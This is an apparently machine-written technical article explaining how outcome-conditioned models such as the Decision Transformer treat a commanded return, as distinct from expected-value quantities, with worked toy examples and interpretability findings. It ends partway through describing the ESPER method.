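# Commanded target and internal value estimate in outcome-conditioned models

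## Models that are told the outcome before they act

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score which actions to choose. Most of its methods either predict how much score an action will bring or adjust the program's behaviour to raise the score. In a smaller family of methods, the model takes a score as input and returns the actions that accompanied such a score in past data. Some of these models take a destination instead of a score. Both kinds are called outcome-conditioned because they predict or choose actions given a stated outcome.

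A person or a program gives such a model a target outcome as part of its input. The network may also compute an estimate of the result it will probably get, which is easy to confuse with the target.

### States, rewards and values

In a small example game, a player starts in room A. Going right earns 2 points and ends the game. Going left earns 1 point and leads to room B, where the player can open a chest for 3 points or walk out for none. Either choice in room B ends the game. The rooms are *states*, the moves are *actions* and the points are *rewards*. One run of the game is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

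The *return* from a moment is the sum of the rewards from then to the end of the episode. A player who goes left and opens the chest has a return of 4 from room A and 3 from room B. Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, as Bista (2026) does in *Reinforcement Learning*, but the plain sum is enough for most of what follows.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state when a particular policy chooses the actions from there on. A policy that tosses a coin in each room gets 3 or 0 points from room B with equal chance, so the value of B is 1.5. From room A, it goes left half the time, for 1 point plus the 1.5 expected from B, and right half the time, for 2 points. The value of A is therefore 2.25, an average that no single game can score. Under a policy that always goes left and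 opens the chest, the value of A is 4, the highest possible score. The value of a state therefore depends on the policy. Many reinforcement-learning systems train a separate network, or a separate output, to predict returns, usually called a *critic*.

### Hindsight labelling

Suppose the coin-tosser plays a thousand games and somebody keeps the record. Most of the play is poor, but every step has a known sequel, and one can write beside it the return that the trajectory went on to collect. This is hindsight labelling. For the small game it yields five kinds of entry:

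| State | Return that followed | Action on record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | left |
| A | 2 | right |
| A | 1 | left |
| B | 3 | open the chest |
| B | 0 | walk out |

Anyone who wants 4 points can now look up "A, 4", go left, collect 1 point, then look up "B, 3" and open the chest. This produces the best possible play from random play data without calculating a value.

Relabelling an episode with the outcome it reached was first done with goals. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) traces the technique to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) made it popular. In hindsight experience replay, when an episode ends somewhere other than its intended goal, the algorithm stores the episode again with the place the agent reached as the goal. This is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does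 but not how the environment responds. However, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that the policy would generally have acted differently given the new goal, so the relabelled trajectory is no longer a sample of that policy's behaviour.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* passed its relabelled episodes to an ordinary value-learning algorithm. Two lines of work in 2019 dropped the value learning. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed one of them, upside-down reinforcement learning, in which the model takes rewards as inputs instead of predicting them. The model receives a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Its training examples come from past experience, and the reward that a stretch of experience brought is treated as the reward that was commanded. Every pair of moments in a trajectory gives one example,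 so a 1,000-step run gives about half a million.

In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. The model should learn the probability of action *a* in state *s* under the command (*d*, *h*), which is to collect a total reward of *d* in *h* steps. They define this probability as the share of recorded segments that began with *a*, among all those that start in *s*, last *h* steps and collect a total reward of *d*. The right action can depend on the number of steps. In their four-state toy environment, a command to collect 1 point in one step calls for a different first move from a command to collect 1 point in two.

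If no recorded segment starts in *s* and collects *d*, the ratio is zero divided by zero and can't be calculated from the data. A neural network trained to approximate the ratio still produces an output, by generalising from commands that do occur. Srivastava and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it often is. For example, someone who has hit a ball a few times can work out that a faster ball needs a harder hit. But the network has no built-in check that the commanded outcome is possible.

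Ghosh and colleagues applied the same idea to goals. Their method commands a goal state, records the agent's trajectory, relabels it with the states the agent actually reached, and trains the policy to imitate it. Even a clumsy trajectory is a successful demonstration of how to reach its last state. Later models accepted more kinds of commands, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes work that conditions on future states and other trajectory statistics as well as on returns.

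### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known model of this type. The model uses the transformer, the network design behind large language models, and learns only from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, without trying out actions during training.

Each trajectory becomes a sequence of tokens in a set order:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

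Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and R is the *return-to-go*, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. Chen and colleagues chose it over the raw reward because the action should depend on rewards still to come, not those already collected. Each reward can still be recovered as the difference between two successive returns-to-go. In the small game, a trajectory that starts in room A and ends with opening the chest is written as 4, A, left, 3, B, open.

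The model takes in the last *K* steps, which make 3*K* tokens. *K* was 20 for the simulated walking robots and 30 or 50 for the Atari games. Each of the three kinds of token has its own linear layer, which turns the token into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that marks the time step. The transformer then processes the sequence under a causal mask, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions. At the position of s₂, for instance, the network predicts a₂ from R₂, s₂ and everything before them.

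Training compares the predicted action with the recorded one. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the two. For discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game, it is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave the recorded action a low probability. The objective is only the average of these losses over all the steps, with no critic and no penalty for a wrong forecast of the return. Chen and colleagues report that also predicting states or returns did not improve performance, though for a separate experiment they built a variant that outputs returns.

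At run time there is no future to add up, so the user supplies the first return-to-go. The loop then goes as follows:

1. The user sets R₁ to the desired total, and the environment supplies the first state.
2. The model predicts an action, and the program executes it.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the current return-to-go, appends the result and the new state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

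The program does the subtraction outside the network. When a user commands 4 in room A, the model goes left and collects 1, and the program then enters 3 as the new target. In the training data, 3 is the label for the good move in room B.

The benefit of telling a model the outcome is clearest when the training data are poor. Chen and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room, and reach a door in the third. It is rewarded only if it reaches the door with the key. After training on 1,000 trajectories of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, while plain imitation of the same data succeeded 1.4% of the time. However, imitating only the successful episodes reached 69.9%, so on this task commanding a high return worked about as well as discarding the failed episodes.

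### A record in training, a request in use

In training, the return-to-go is computed after the episode ends, from the rewards that followed, so it matches the actual return in every training example. When the model is used, the same input is a request. Luo and Zhu (2026) point out in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* that the user has to specify it because nobody knows the true return-to-go in advance.

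Practitioners commonly command a higher return than any in the training data. For the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues set the first return-to-go to about five times the highest return in the dataset. Schmidhuber suggests, as one option, commanding twice the most reward the agent has ever obtained. Neither number is a forecast of what the agent will obtain. Srivastava and colleagues state that the input to their model "is not an expected value", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the Decision Transformer's return as a behavioural target, not an estimated value function.

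A command can be impossible to meet. If the command is 10 in room A, where the maximum is 4, even a model that plays perfectly falls short. It goes left and collects 1, and the program enters 9 as the new return-to-go. It then opens the chest and collects 3, and the game ends with 6 points still outstanding. No training sequence looks like this, because in a recorded trajectory the last return-to-go always equals the last reward. Negative rewards can also push an initially reasonable command out of reach, since subtracting a loss raises the return-to-go. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this in a simulated moon landing and capped the command at an estimate of the highest return the environment allows.

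A model may not achieve the return it is commanded to, and the evidence on how often this happens has shifted. Chen and colleagues varied the commanded return over a wide range and found it highly correlated with the achieved return on every task, with a nearly perfect match on Pong and on two of the walking robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested the Decision Transformer and several of its descendants at commands spaced 100 points apart, with 30 episodes for each, and found a significant gap between the commanded and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return barely changed with the command. The choice of data may partly explain the conflicting HalfCheetah results. Bista lists a narrow spread of returns in the dataset among the usual reasons a model ignores its command, and Chen and colleagues used data from an agent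 at many stages of learning.

The double role has also caused engineering problems. Some versions of the Decision Transformer continue to learn while acting. They act under a command for a high return, achieve a lower one, and then relabel the episode with the return they achieved. Luo and Zhu showed that this relabelling breaks a common class of training algorithms, which compare how probable an action is now with how probable it was when the model took it. The model took the action under the high command, but after relabelling, the algorithm treats it as taken under the lower one. In a robotic door-opening task, the model learned nothing until Luo and Zhu removed the relabelling.

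Hindsight labelling also discards every failure to reach the original target. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises goal-conditioned imitation for this. If an agent set out for one place and reached another, the training data keep the place it reached and drop the evidence that its actions were wrong for the place it set out for. The same holds for returns, so a model trained purely on hindsight labels has had no training example in which the outcome differed from the command.

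### Looking inside: activations, attention and probes

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. In the Decision Transformer for the walking robots, each token has a vector of 128 activations, and three layers update it in turn. If the model forms an estimate of the return it will probably get, that estimate must be somewhere in these vectors.

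*Attention* moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, a layer computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value (this "value" is unrelated to value functions). To update position *i*, the layer takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every permitted position *j*, converts the results into positive weights wᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector at *j*. The model predicts the action at the state token, which comes directly after the return-to-go token, so a single attention step can carry the commanded return to the state token's position.

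A *linear probe* is a small model that estimates a quantity from the activations of a larger one. The researcher runs the large model on many inputs, saves the activation vector **h** at a chosen layer and position, and records the quantity of interest *y* for each input, for example the return that followed. The researcher then fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**h** + *b* is as close as possible to *y*, and checks the fit on held-out inputs. The large model does not change. A good fit means that a linear function of the vector can approximate *y*, or something that varied along with *y* in the probe's data. It does not establish whether the model uses that information or where the information came from.

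In room A, no play can earn more than 4 points, but a user sets the first return-to-go to 10. A researcher has trained a linear probe to predict the return from the activations at the state token. The probe was accurate every time on the recorded games it was trained on, but in this game it predicts 10. It may be detecting the model's own estimate of the return, or only the target the user set.

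## What the commanded return does inside the model

Researchers describe the return-to-go token as an order to fulfil, as evidence about the future, or as a label for the skill of whoever produced the trajectory. All three descriptions fit the training procedure, but they predict different behaviour.

### Order, evidence or skill label

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the desired return "acts like a command". If so, the model should finish each episode near the commanded total, whether high or low. It should also adjust its behavior during the episode. When rewards come in faster than the command requires, the return-to-go drops quickly, and the model should then collect reward more slowly so that the return-to-go ends near zero.

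The evidence reading stays closer to the training procedure. In training, the return-to-go is a true fact about how the episode continued, and the model uses it to guess the recorded action. By Bayes' rule, the ideal guess is

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

The first factor is how often the recorded players took action *a* in state *s*. The fraction compares how often the return R followed that action with how often it followed state *s* overall. In the small game, the coin-tosser goes left from room A half the time. Half of those moves lead to a return of 4, as do a quarter of all games from room A. The probability of "left" given a return of 4 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.

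If a return is equally likely after every action, the fraction is 1 and the token makes no difference. On this reading, a command matters only where different actions went with different returns in the training data. (A high return can also be evidence of plain luck, which causes a failure of its own.)

The skill-label reading appears in the original Decision Transformer paper, where Chen and colleagues write that the desired return specifies which "skill" to query. When a dataset mixes several players, a return is evidence about the player as well as the move. Suppose half the recorded games come from the coin-tosser and half from an expert who always goes left and opens the chest. The expert always gets 4 and the coin-tosser gets 4 a quarter of the time, so a game with a return of 4 is the expert's with probability 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A model commanded to get 4 would then tend to copy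 the expert's habits, including any that don't affect the score. On this reading, a low command would produce weak play, whereas if the command worked as an order, it would produce skilful play aimed at a low score.

Earlier moves can also reveal what kind of player made them. When Chen and colleagues cut the model's context from 50 steps to one on Pong, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. On Breakout, a cut from 30 steps to one lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9. They hypothesize that context allows the transformer to "identify which policy generated the actions". History could help for other reasons, and the experiment does not separate them. But if the hypothesis is right, the history can conflict with the commanded return. After twenty steps of mediocre play, the history points to a mediocre player even if the return-to-go is high.

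### A gridworld model taken apart

Joseph Bloom, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), trained a model small enough that he could identify which components produce some of its responses to the commanded return. The agent moves around a grid by going forward or turning left or right. It earns up to 1 point for reaching a green goal square, less the longer it takes. If it walks into a wall or a moving obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. If it runs out of time, it gets 0. Bloom trained the model on trajectories that a conventional reinforcement-learning agent produced while learning the task.

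Bloom compared the model's behaviour at three commands. The highest was 0.90, because the time penalty puts a full point out of reach.

| Behaviour | Command −1 | Command 0 | Command 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

The column for −1 is the most informative. The model does not walk into the nearest wall, which is often the quickest way to obey an order to lose a point. It also avoids the goal, which a simple skill label does not explain well because a clumsy player has no reason to do so. The evidence reading explains this avoidance directly, since no recorded episode with a return of −1 contains a step onto the goal, which would have earned a positive reward.

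The achieved return forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the command, instead of a straight line. The two agree at −1, at 0 and near 1. No training episode had a return between −1 and 0, so the training data contain no behaviour that matches commands in that range. Between 0 and 1 there is a real mismatch, with a command of 0.3 yielding about 0.8. To get 0.3, the agent would have to arrive late by the right number of steps, which Bloom thought difficult with obstacles moving at random. A commenter objected that random delays should average out. Bloom conceded that they might with unlimited data, but pointed out that the training set has far more returns near 0.8 than near 0.3, and that arriving at the wrong time probably adds little to the training loss.

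The model has one attention layer with two heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. The layer is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The context holds only the current return-to-go and the current state. Bloom removed the normalisation steps so that he could write each action's score as a sum of contributions from the components. For most of the analysis, he tracked the score for "forward" minus the score for "right". If **w**_F and **w**_R are the output weights for the two actions, a component that adds the vector **c** at the state token changes this difference by (**w**_F − **w**_R)·**c**.

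The model turns the return-to-go into a vector by multiplying it by a learned direction. The dot product of that direction with **w**_F − **w**_R is about 1.13. If an attention head copied the vector unchanged to the state token, a command of 0.90 would raise "forward" relative to "right" by about 1.0, and a command of −1 would lower it by about 1.1. The same direction barely separates "right" from "left" (−0.16). A higher command therefore favors "forward" over both other actions, provided that attention carries the vector to the state token.

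The state also affects the forward score. By Bloom's rough calculation, the square directly ahead adds 1.42 to the score if it is the goal, 0.27 if it is empty and 0.14 if it holds an obstacle, and subtracts 3.17 if it is a wall. The wall's effect is larger in magnitude than that of any command in the table, which would explain why the model avoids walls under all three commands.

Bloom used mean ablation, replacing the output of one component at a time with its average, to find out which components produce which behaviour. Without head 0, the model entered the goal from above when commanded to get a return of −1. Without the MLP, it approached the goal from the left under the same command. So goal avoidance depends on different components on different sides of the goal. Without head 1, the model walked into obstacles when commanded to get 0.90.

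The model avoids obstacles through head 1, which divides its attention between the return token and the state token. When the square ahead is empty, more of the head's attention goes to the return token, which raises the forward score. When something is in the way, attention shifts to the state token. The return token then raises the forward score less, and the information that the head copies from the state token lowers it further. The MLP amplifies the result.

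Bloom summarises what the model learned as rules of the form (RTG, f(State) → Action), where RTG is the return-to-go and f(State) is a feature such as "obstacle ahead". Under one such rule, the model would turn when the RTG is 0.90 and there is an obstacle ahead. He reports no component that estimates how the episode will end, though he did not set out to find one.

Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept and says it is not rigorous. He used only linear attribution, which could miss counterexamples, and he tuned the training to make the model easier to interpret. The goal is always in the same corner, so the model has many ways to locate it. The input also codes objects as plain numbers, 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, which makes an obstacle look like three quarters of a goal. Bloom later got mostly similar results with a better encoding. He considers the study only weak evidence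 that the same methods will work on more complicated models.

The task only partly tests the interpretation that the model treats the commanded return as an order. All the reward comes at the end, so the return-to-go stays constant throughout the episode and the model never has to respond to a falling target.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes a later model of Bloom's, a three-layer Decision Transformer trained to simulate two versions of the same agent. One version chooses its actions with slightly more randomness than in training, and the other with much more. A return in this data is therefore partly a skill label, since it helps indicate which version was playing.

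### How far larger models follow the command

The 2021 sweeps, in which the achieved return rose with the command on every task, used "medium-replay" data for the walking robots. These data contain everything an agent recorded while learning, up to about a third of an expert's score, so they cover many levels of skill. Chen and colleagues also asked whether a high command merely selects the better part of the data. Over eight robot tasks, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, a model that imitated only the best-scoring tenth of the data averaged 56.7, and one that imitated everything averaged 39.5. On these tasks, the command worked about as well as training on only the best tenth, as one would expect of a skill label. On Breakout, the data were a 1% sample of another agent's recorded play. Imitating the best tenth scored 28.5 there, while the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, so it must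 also have learned from the weaker games.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that achieved returns followed commands much less closely. For each dataset, they chose seven evenly spaced commands between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, rescaled that range to 0–100, and measured the average gap between commanded and achieved return. A model that always landed in the middle of the range would have an error of 28.6. On HalfCheetah, the Decision Transformer's error was 7.2 with medium-replay data, which agrees with the 2021 sweep, and 36.9 with "medium" data, which come from a single policy.

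The strongest evidence against reading the commanded return as an order comes from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Tanaka and colleagues plotted the return-to-go through each episode. A model following an order would collect reward more slowly as the return-to-go approached zero. The Decision Transformer's return-to-go fell in nearly a straight line and ended far below zero for every command they tried, which means the robot kept earning reward at about the same rate after it had met its target.

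Tanaka and colleagues trace this to attention. Because attention weights sum to 1, more weight on states and actions leaves less for returns. In the first layer of the Ant model, the state token that predicts the action drew mostly on other state tokens and very little on return tokens. Attention weights are weak evidence, since a small weight on a large vector can still have a large effect, so they also changed the design. Their model processes states and actions in one sequence and returns in another. An added attention step can draw only on the returns, and another mechanism rescales each state and action vector according to the return-to-go at the same time step. On Ant with medium-replay data, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5.

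On HalfCheetah with medium data it fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely lopsided distribution of returns in that dataset. On the evidence reading, this matters because when one policy produced all the data, the return carries little information about which action the policy took. A new architecture can make the model use the command, but it cannot supply a connection between commands and actions that is missing from the data.

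### Which return tokens the model needs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that most of the return tokens are redundant. Because successive returns-to-go differ by one reward, a whole window of them,

R₁, R₂, …, R_t,

carries the same information as the latest one plus the past rewards:

r₁, r₂, …, r_{t−1}, R_t.

Only R_t concerns the future. In the standard theory of decisions under partial information, an agent's past observations and actions contain everything it needs to know about the present state, so past rewards add no information about it.

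The argument concerns what an agent needs to act well, but the training task is to predict what the recorded player did. Past rewards could help with that prediction by hinting at who was playing, but only where the observations and actions do not already reveal the rewards. Wang and colleagues make exceptions for tasks in which rewards carry information about a hidden state and tasks in which similar-looking states bring very different rewards.

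One outcome-conditioned transformer removes all the return tokens from its input, which shortens the input by a third. The latest return-to-go enters at the end instead, where it rescales and shifts the vector that produces the action. With medium data, the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4 on the one-legged robot Hopper and from 42.5 to 43.0 on HalfCheetah.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the original design but masked the old return tokens, so that the model could still use the latest one. Across nine datasets, scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. If the redundant tokens had caused most of the harm, masking them should have helped more. The new model's larger gains seem to come from how the latest return enters the computation. The experiments measured how much reward the models collected, not how closely they matched a range of commands, so they do not show that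 the new model follows its command better.

### Training a model to respond

Yang and Zhang reported that the commanded return made almost no difference on HalfCheetah, but this partly reflects the commands they chose. They used the same range, from −280 to 12,135, for all three HalfCheetah datasets. The top of that range is an expert's return, so most of the commands are well above the typical return in the medium and medium-replay data. Tanaka and colleagues kept their commands within the range of returns in the data. Together, the results suggest that the Decision Transformer follows commands within the range of returns that a varied dataset covers, and that its performance levels off for commands above that range.

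On HalfCheetah with medium data, the Decision Transformer's achieved return barely changes with the commanded return. Yang and Zhang score each model by the root-mean-square gap between the two, on a scale where 100 is expert play. The Decision Transformer typically achieves a return of about 42.6 on this task. A model that achieved 42.6 under every command would have an error of about 29.8, and the Decision Transformer's measured error was 29.2.

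With a mixture of medium and expert data, the error was lower, at 19.8. A model with two settings, scoring 43 for low commands and 87 for high ones, would have an error of about 18.5. Other response curves could produce a similar error, but a label with two skill levels is enough to explain it.

Their remedy, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a requirement that a higher command must never lead to a worse action. A critic Q(s, a) estimates the return that follows action *a* in state *s*. If π(s, R) is the action the model chooses under the command R, the requirement is

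∂Q(s, π(s, R)) / ∂R ≥ 0.

Computing this derivative is slow, so training uses a comparison instead:

1. The model predicts an action *a* under the original returns-to-go.
2. The program adds a random amount δ to every return-to-go in the window, and the model predicts a second action, *a*′.
3. The critic scores both actions.
4. If δ is positive and *a*′ scores lower, or δ is negative and *a*′ scores higher, the loss increases by |Q(s, *a*′) − Q(s, *a*)|. Otherwise it does not change.

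Suppose that in room B of the small game, a command of 3 makes the model open the chest and a command of 5 makes it walk out. The critic values the chest at 3 and the exit at 0, so the penalty is 3. If both commands lead to the chest, there is no penalty. The rule fixes only the order of the actions, so the usual imitation loss is still needed to tie particular commands to particular returns.

The table gives the errors for HalfCheetah and the average over nine datasets from three robots. QT is an earlier variant that trains the model to choose actions its critic rates highly.

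| Data | Decision Transformer | QT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 19.8 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Average of nine datasets | 21.4 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

QT collects more reward than the Decision Transformer, with summed scores of 808.6 against 685.4 on the nine datasets, but its average error is larger. Yang and Zhang explain that methods of this type push the model toward the highest-value action regardless of the command. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its command.

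Q-ALIGN DT also depends on a critic that keeps learning alongside the model. When Yang and Zhang froze the critic after its initial training, the average error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. The model's improved response to the command thus relies on a separate network for value information that the Decision Transformer's own training does not provide.

### A readable command with little effect

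A probe can easily recover the commanded return from a model's activations even when the command has almost no effect on the model's actions. At the return token's own position, a probe can recover the number before attention has moved any information, so recovering it there is not evidence of how the model chooses its actions.

The command reaches the state token only through attention, and its signal there may be weak. A probe can still detect a weak signal by giving it a large weight, as long as the rest of the vector does not obscure it. Training makes the layers that produce the action use the command only as far as it helps predict the recorded action, and with data from a single policy it hardly helps. None of these studies trained a probe to measure how much information about the command remains at the state token. But on HalfCheetah with medium data, a probe could in principle tell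 a command of 6,000 from one of 12,000 while the robot ran much the same way under both.

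## The different quantities called expected return

A model's "expected return" could mean any of several numbers. An expected return is an average over possible futures, so it depends on which agent acts in those futures and which futures the average excludes.

### Five quantities at one state

Let C be the command, s the current state and R the return from that state onwards. Five quantities need separate names:

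1. The *command*, C, is the number that a user or a program enters.
2. The *return if the command is true*, E[R | s, R = C], is the average over only those recorded episodes that passed through s and went on to collect C. They all collected C, so the average is C.
3. The *behaviour value* is the average over all recorded continuations from s.
4. The *policy value* is the average return when the model itself acts from s under the command C, while the program lowers the return-to-go after each reward.
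5. The *optimal value* is the highest average return that any policy could obtain from s.

The first two quantities are always equal, but the command is an input and the other is a forecast. The forecast is right for a recorded episode labeled C, but it may be badly wrong for one where a user has just typed C.

Averaging the returns in the training data gives the behaviour value. The policy value is harder to get because the commanded model produced none of those data. One can run the model many times and average the returns, or estimate the value from the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes the second approach as off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy generated.

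In the small game with two rooms, the behaviour value of room A is 2.25 and its optimal value is 4. A well-trained model gets a return of 4 under a command of 4 and a return of 1 under a command of 1. The policy value equals the command in both cases because the model's moves fully determine the return.

### A game with two slot machines

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which chance makes these quantities differ. The player chooses once among three actions, two of which are gambles.

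| Action | Possible returns | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| a₁ | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| a₂ | always 1 | 1 |

The player in the training data takes each action a third of the time, so the behaviour value is (−5 − 2.5 + 1) / 3, or about −2.17. The optimal value is 1, which anyone can get by choosing a₂.

Now suppose a user commands a return of 1. In 300 recorded games, the player chose each action about 100 times. Action a₂ paid 1 in all 100 of its games and a₁ paid 1 in about 50. The label 1 therefore appears on 150 games, and a₁ is the recorded action in a third of them. A model that imitates those games chooses a₁ one time in three and a₂ two times in three, for a policy value of

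(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 ≈ −0.17.

The model loses money on average, even though a safe action pays exactly what the user asked for. The 50 games in which a₁ lost are labeled −6, so they do not affect what the model does under a command of 1. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

This command happens to equal the optimal value. The two differ when the user commands the largest prize, 5. Only a₀ ever produced 5, so the model always chooses a₀ and gets −5 on average.

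| Game | Command | Return if the command is true | Behaviour value | Policy value | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 4 | 4 | 2.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Two rooms | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Slot machines | 1 | 1 | −2.17 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Slot machines | 5 | 5 | −2.17 | −5 | 1 |

In the last row, "the model's own expectation" could be 5 if the model treats the command as a fact about the game. It could be −2.17 if the model forecasts what the recorded player would get, or −5 if it forecasts its own result. An accurate estimate of the optimal value would be 1. Someone who claims a model has an expectation needs to say which of these numbers the expectation should match.

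A command of −15, the largest loss, also makes the model choose a₀ every time, because only a₀ ever led to that loss. Two commands 20 points apart therefore produce the same behaviour and the same policy value.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) calls a model *consistent* when its policy value is close to its command. In the paper's example, one action yields a return of 100 only 1% of the time, while another always yields 10. Given a command of 100, the model chooses the first action and averages a return of 1. The errors Yang and Zhang measured for the walking robots are failures of consistency in this sense.

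### What the ideal policy knows about an action

The Bayes formula for the ideal guess accounts for these results:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) equals P(R | s) × P(a | s, R) because both are the probability that a recorded game in state s contains the action a and the return R.

In the slot-machine game, the overall probability of a return of 1 is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. The ratio P(R | s, a) / P(R | s) is therefore 0 for a₀, 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for a₁ and 1 / 0.5 = 2 for a₂. Multiplying each ratio by the action's one-third share of the training data gives probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, as before. The share of a₁ stays the same because its ratio is 1, which means that a return of 1 is no evidence for or against a₁ having been chosen.

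The formula uses the probability that an action leads to exactly the commanded return. The average return of the action does not appear in it. If the losing payout of a₁ were −600 instead of −6, every probability in the calculation for a command of 1 would stay the same, and so would the model's behaviour. The policy value would fall from −0.17 to about −99. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe the ideal policy as the behaviour policy reweighted by the distribution of future returns. A single command picks out one point of that distribution, whereas a value is an average over all of it. (The formula describes the ideal output. Whether a network that produces this output also computes a value along the way is a separate matter.)

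The model's choice depends as much on how often the recorded player chose an action as on how well the action works. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action and a bad one each return either 1 or 0. Suppose the good action returns 1 in 90% of cases but the player chose it only 10% of the time, while the bad one returns 1 in 10% of cases and the player chose it 90% of the time. In 9% of all games the player chose the good action and got 1, and in another 9% the player chose the bad action and got 1, so a model given a command of 1 chooses each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the recorded player and 0.9 for the good action. The only other return in the data is 0, and a command of 0 makes the model choose the bad action almost every time.

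### When conditioning on success is safe

The model in that last example improved on the recorded player, unlike the model that targeted the 5-point prize. Russo (2026) explains the difference in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. When the outcome is either success or failure and the model imitates the actions from successful episodes, its chance of success is never lower than the recorded player's. This is because P(success | s, a) is both the probability in Bayes' formula and the action's average score, so the reweighting favours actions in proportion to their value.

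The improvement can be tiny. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the recorded player chooses equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action. At each state, the relative improvement from one such choice equals the variance of the success rates across the player's actions, divided by the square of their mean. Here that is 0.005² / 0.5² = 0.0001.

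Returns with more than two values must be converted to successes and failures before the guarantee applies. Russo rescales them to between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the slot-machine game, −15 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, which gives a₀, a₁ and a₂ success rates of 0.5, 0.625 and 0.8. A policy that imitates the successes would choose these actions about 26%, 32% and 42% of the time, for an average return of −1.69. This is better than the recorded player's −2.17, as guaranteed, but far worse than the −0.17 obtained with a command of 1.

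Commanding a particular return, or any return above a threshold, replaces the true objective with a substitute. This can separate good actions from bad ones more sharply, as the command of 1 did, or favour volatile actions, as the command of 5 did. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 actions. One action averages 0.9 with little variation, while the others average 0.5 and tend toward the extremes. Raising the threshold for success improves the policy at first. At very high thresholds, the policy becomes worse than the recorded player's because the reliable action seldom meets them while the volatile ones still do.

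### Outcomes that an agent can reproduce

Paster and colleagues work out which commands a model can fulfil every time. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if the expected distance between the commanded outcome and the achieved one is zero. Their theorem assumes a perfectly trained model and an outcome that does occur in the data. It holds that a goal z is consistently achievable exactly when

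P(next state | history of states and actions) = P(next state | history of states and actions, outcome z)

at every step. In other words, someone who already knows the history must learn nothing about the environment's next response from being told the outcome. A return of 1 fails this test in the slot-machine game. Action a₁ wins half the time, but among games with a return of 1 it wins every time. As Russo puts it, a policy can imitate the actions in successful episodes but "cannot re-create the luck".

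The theorem also suggests a remedy, labeling episodes with something the player controls. If the label is the action itself, it passes the test, because it adds no information beyond the action. One can then replace each label with the average return of the episodes that share it, which here is −5 for a₀, −2.5 for a₁ and 1 for a₂. A model trained on these labels always chooses a₂ when given a command of 1.

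Longer games have no such obvious label, so Paster and colleagues built a method called ESPER that learns one. It works in three phases:

1. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters, and a second network tries to predict the next state with the help of the cluster. The first network learns to make those predictions worse, which strips the clusters of information about luck. It must also keep the clusters useful for predicting actions, since otherwise it could put every trajectory in a single cluster.
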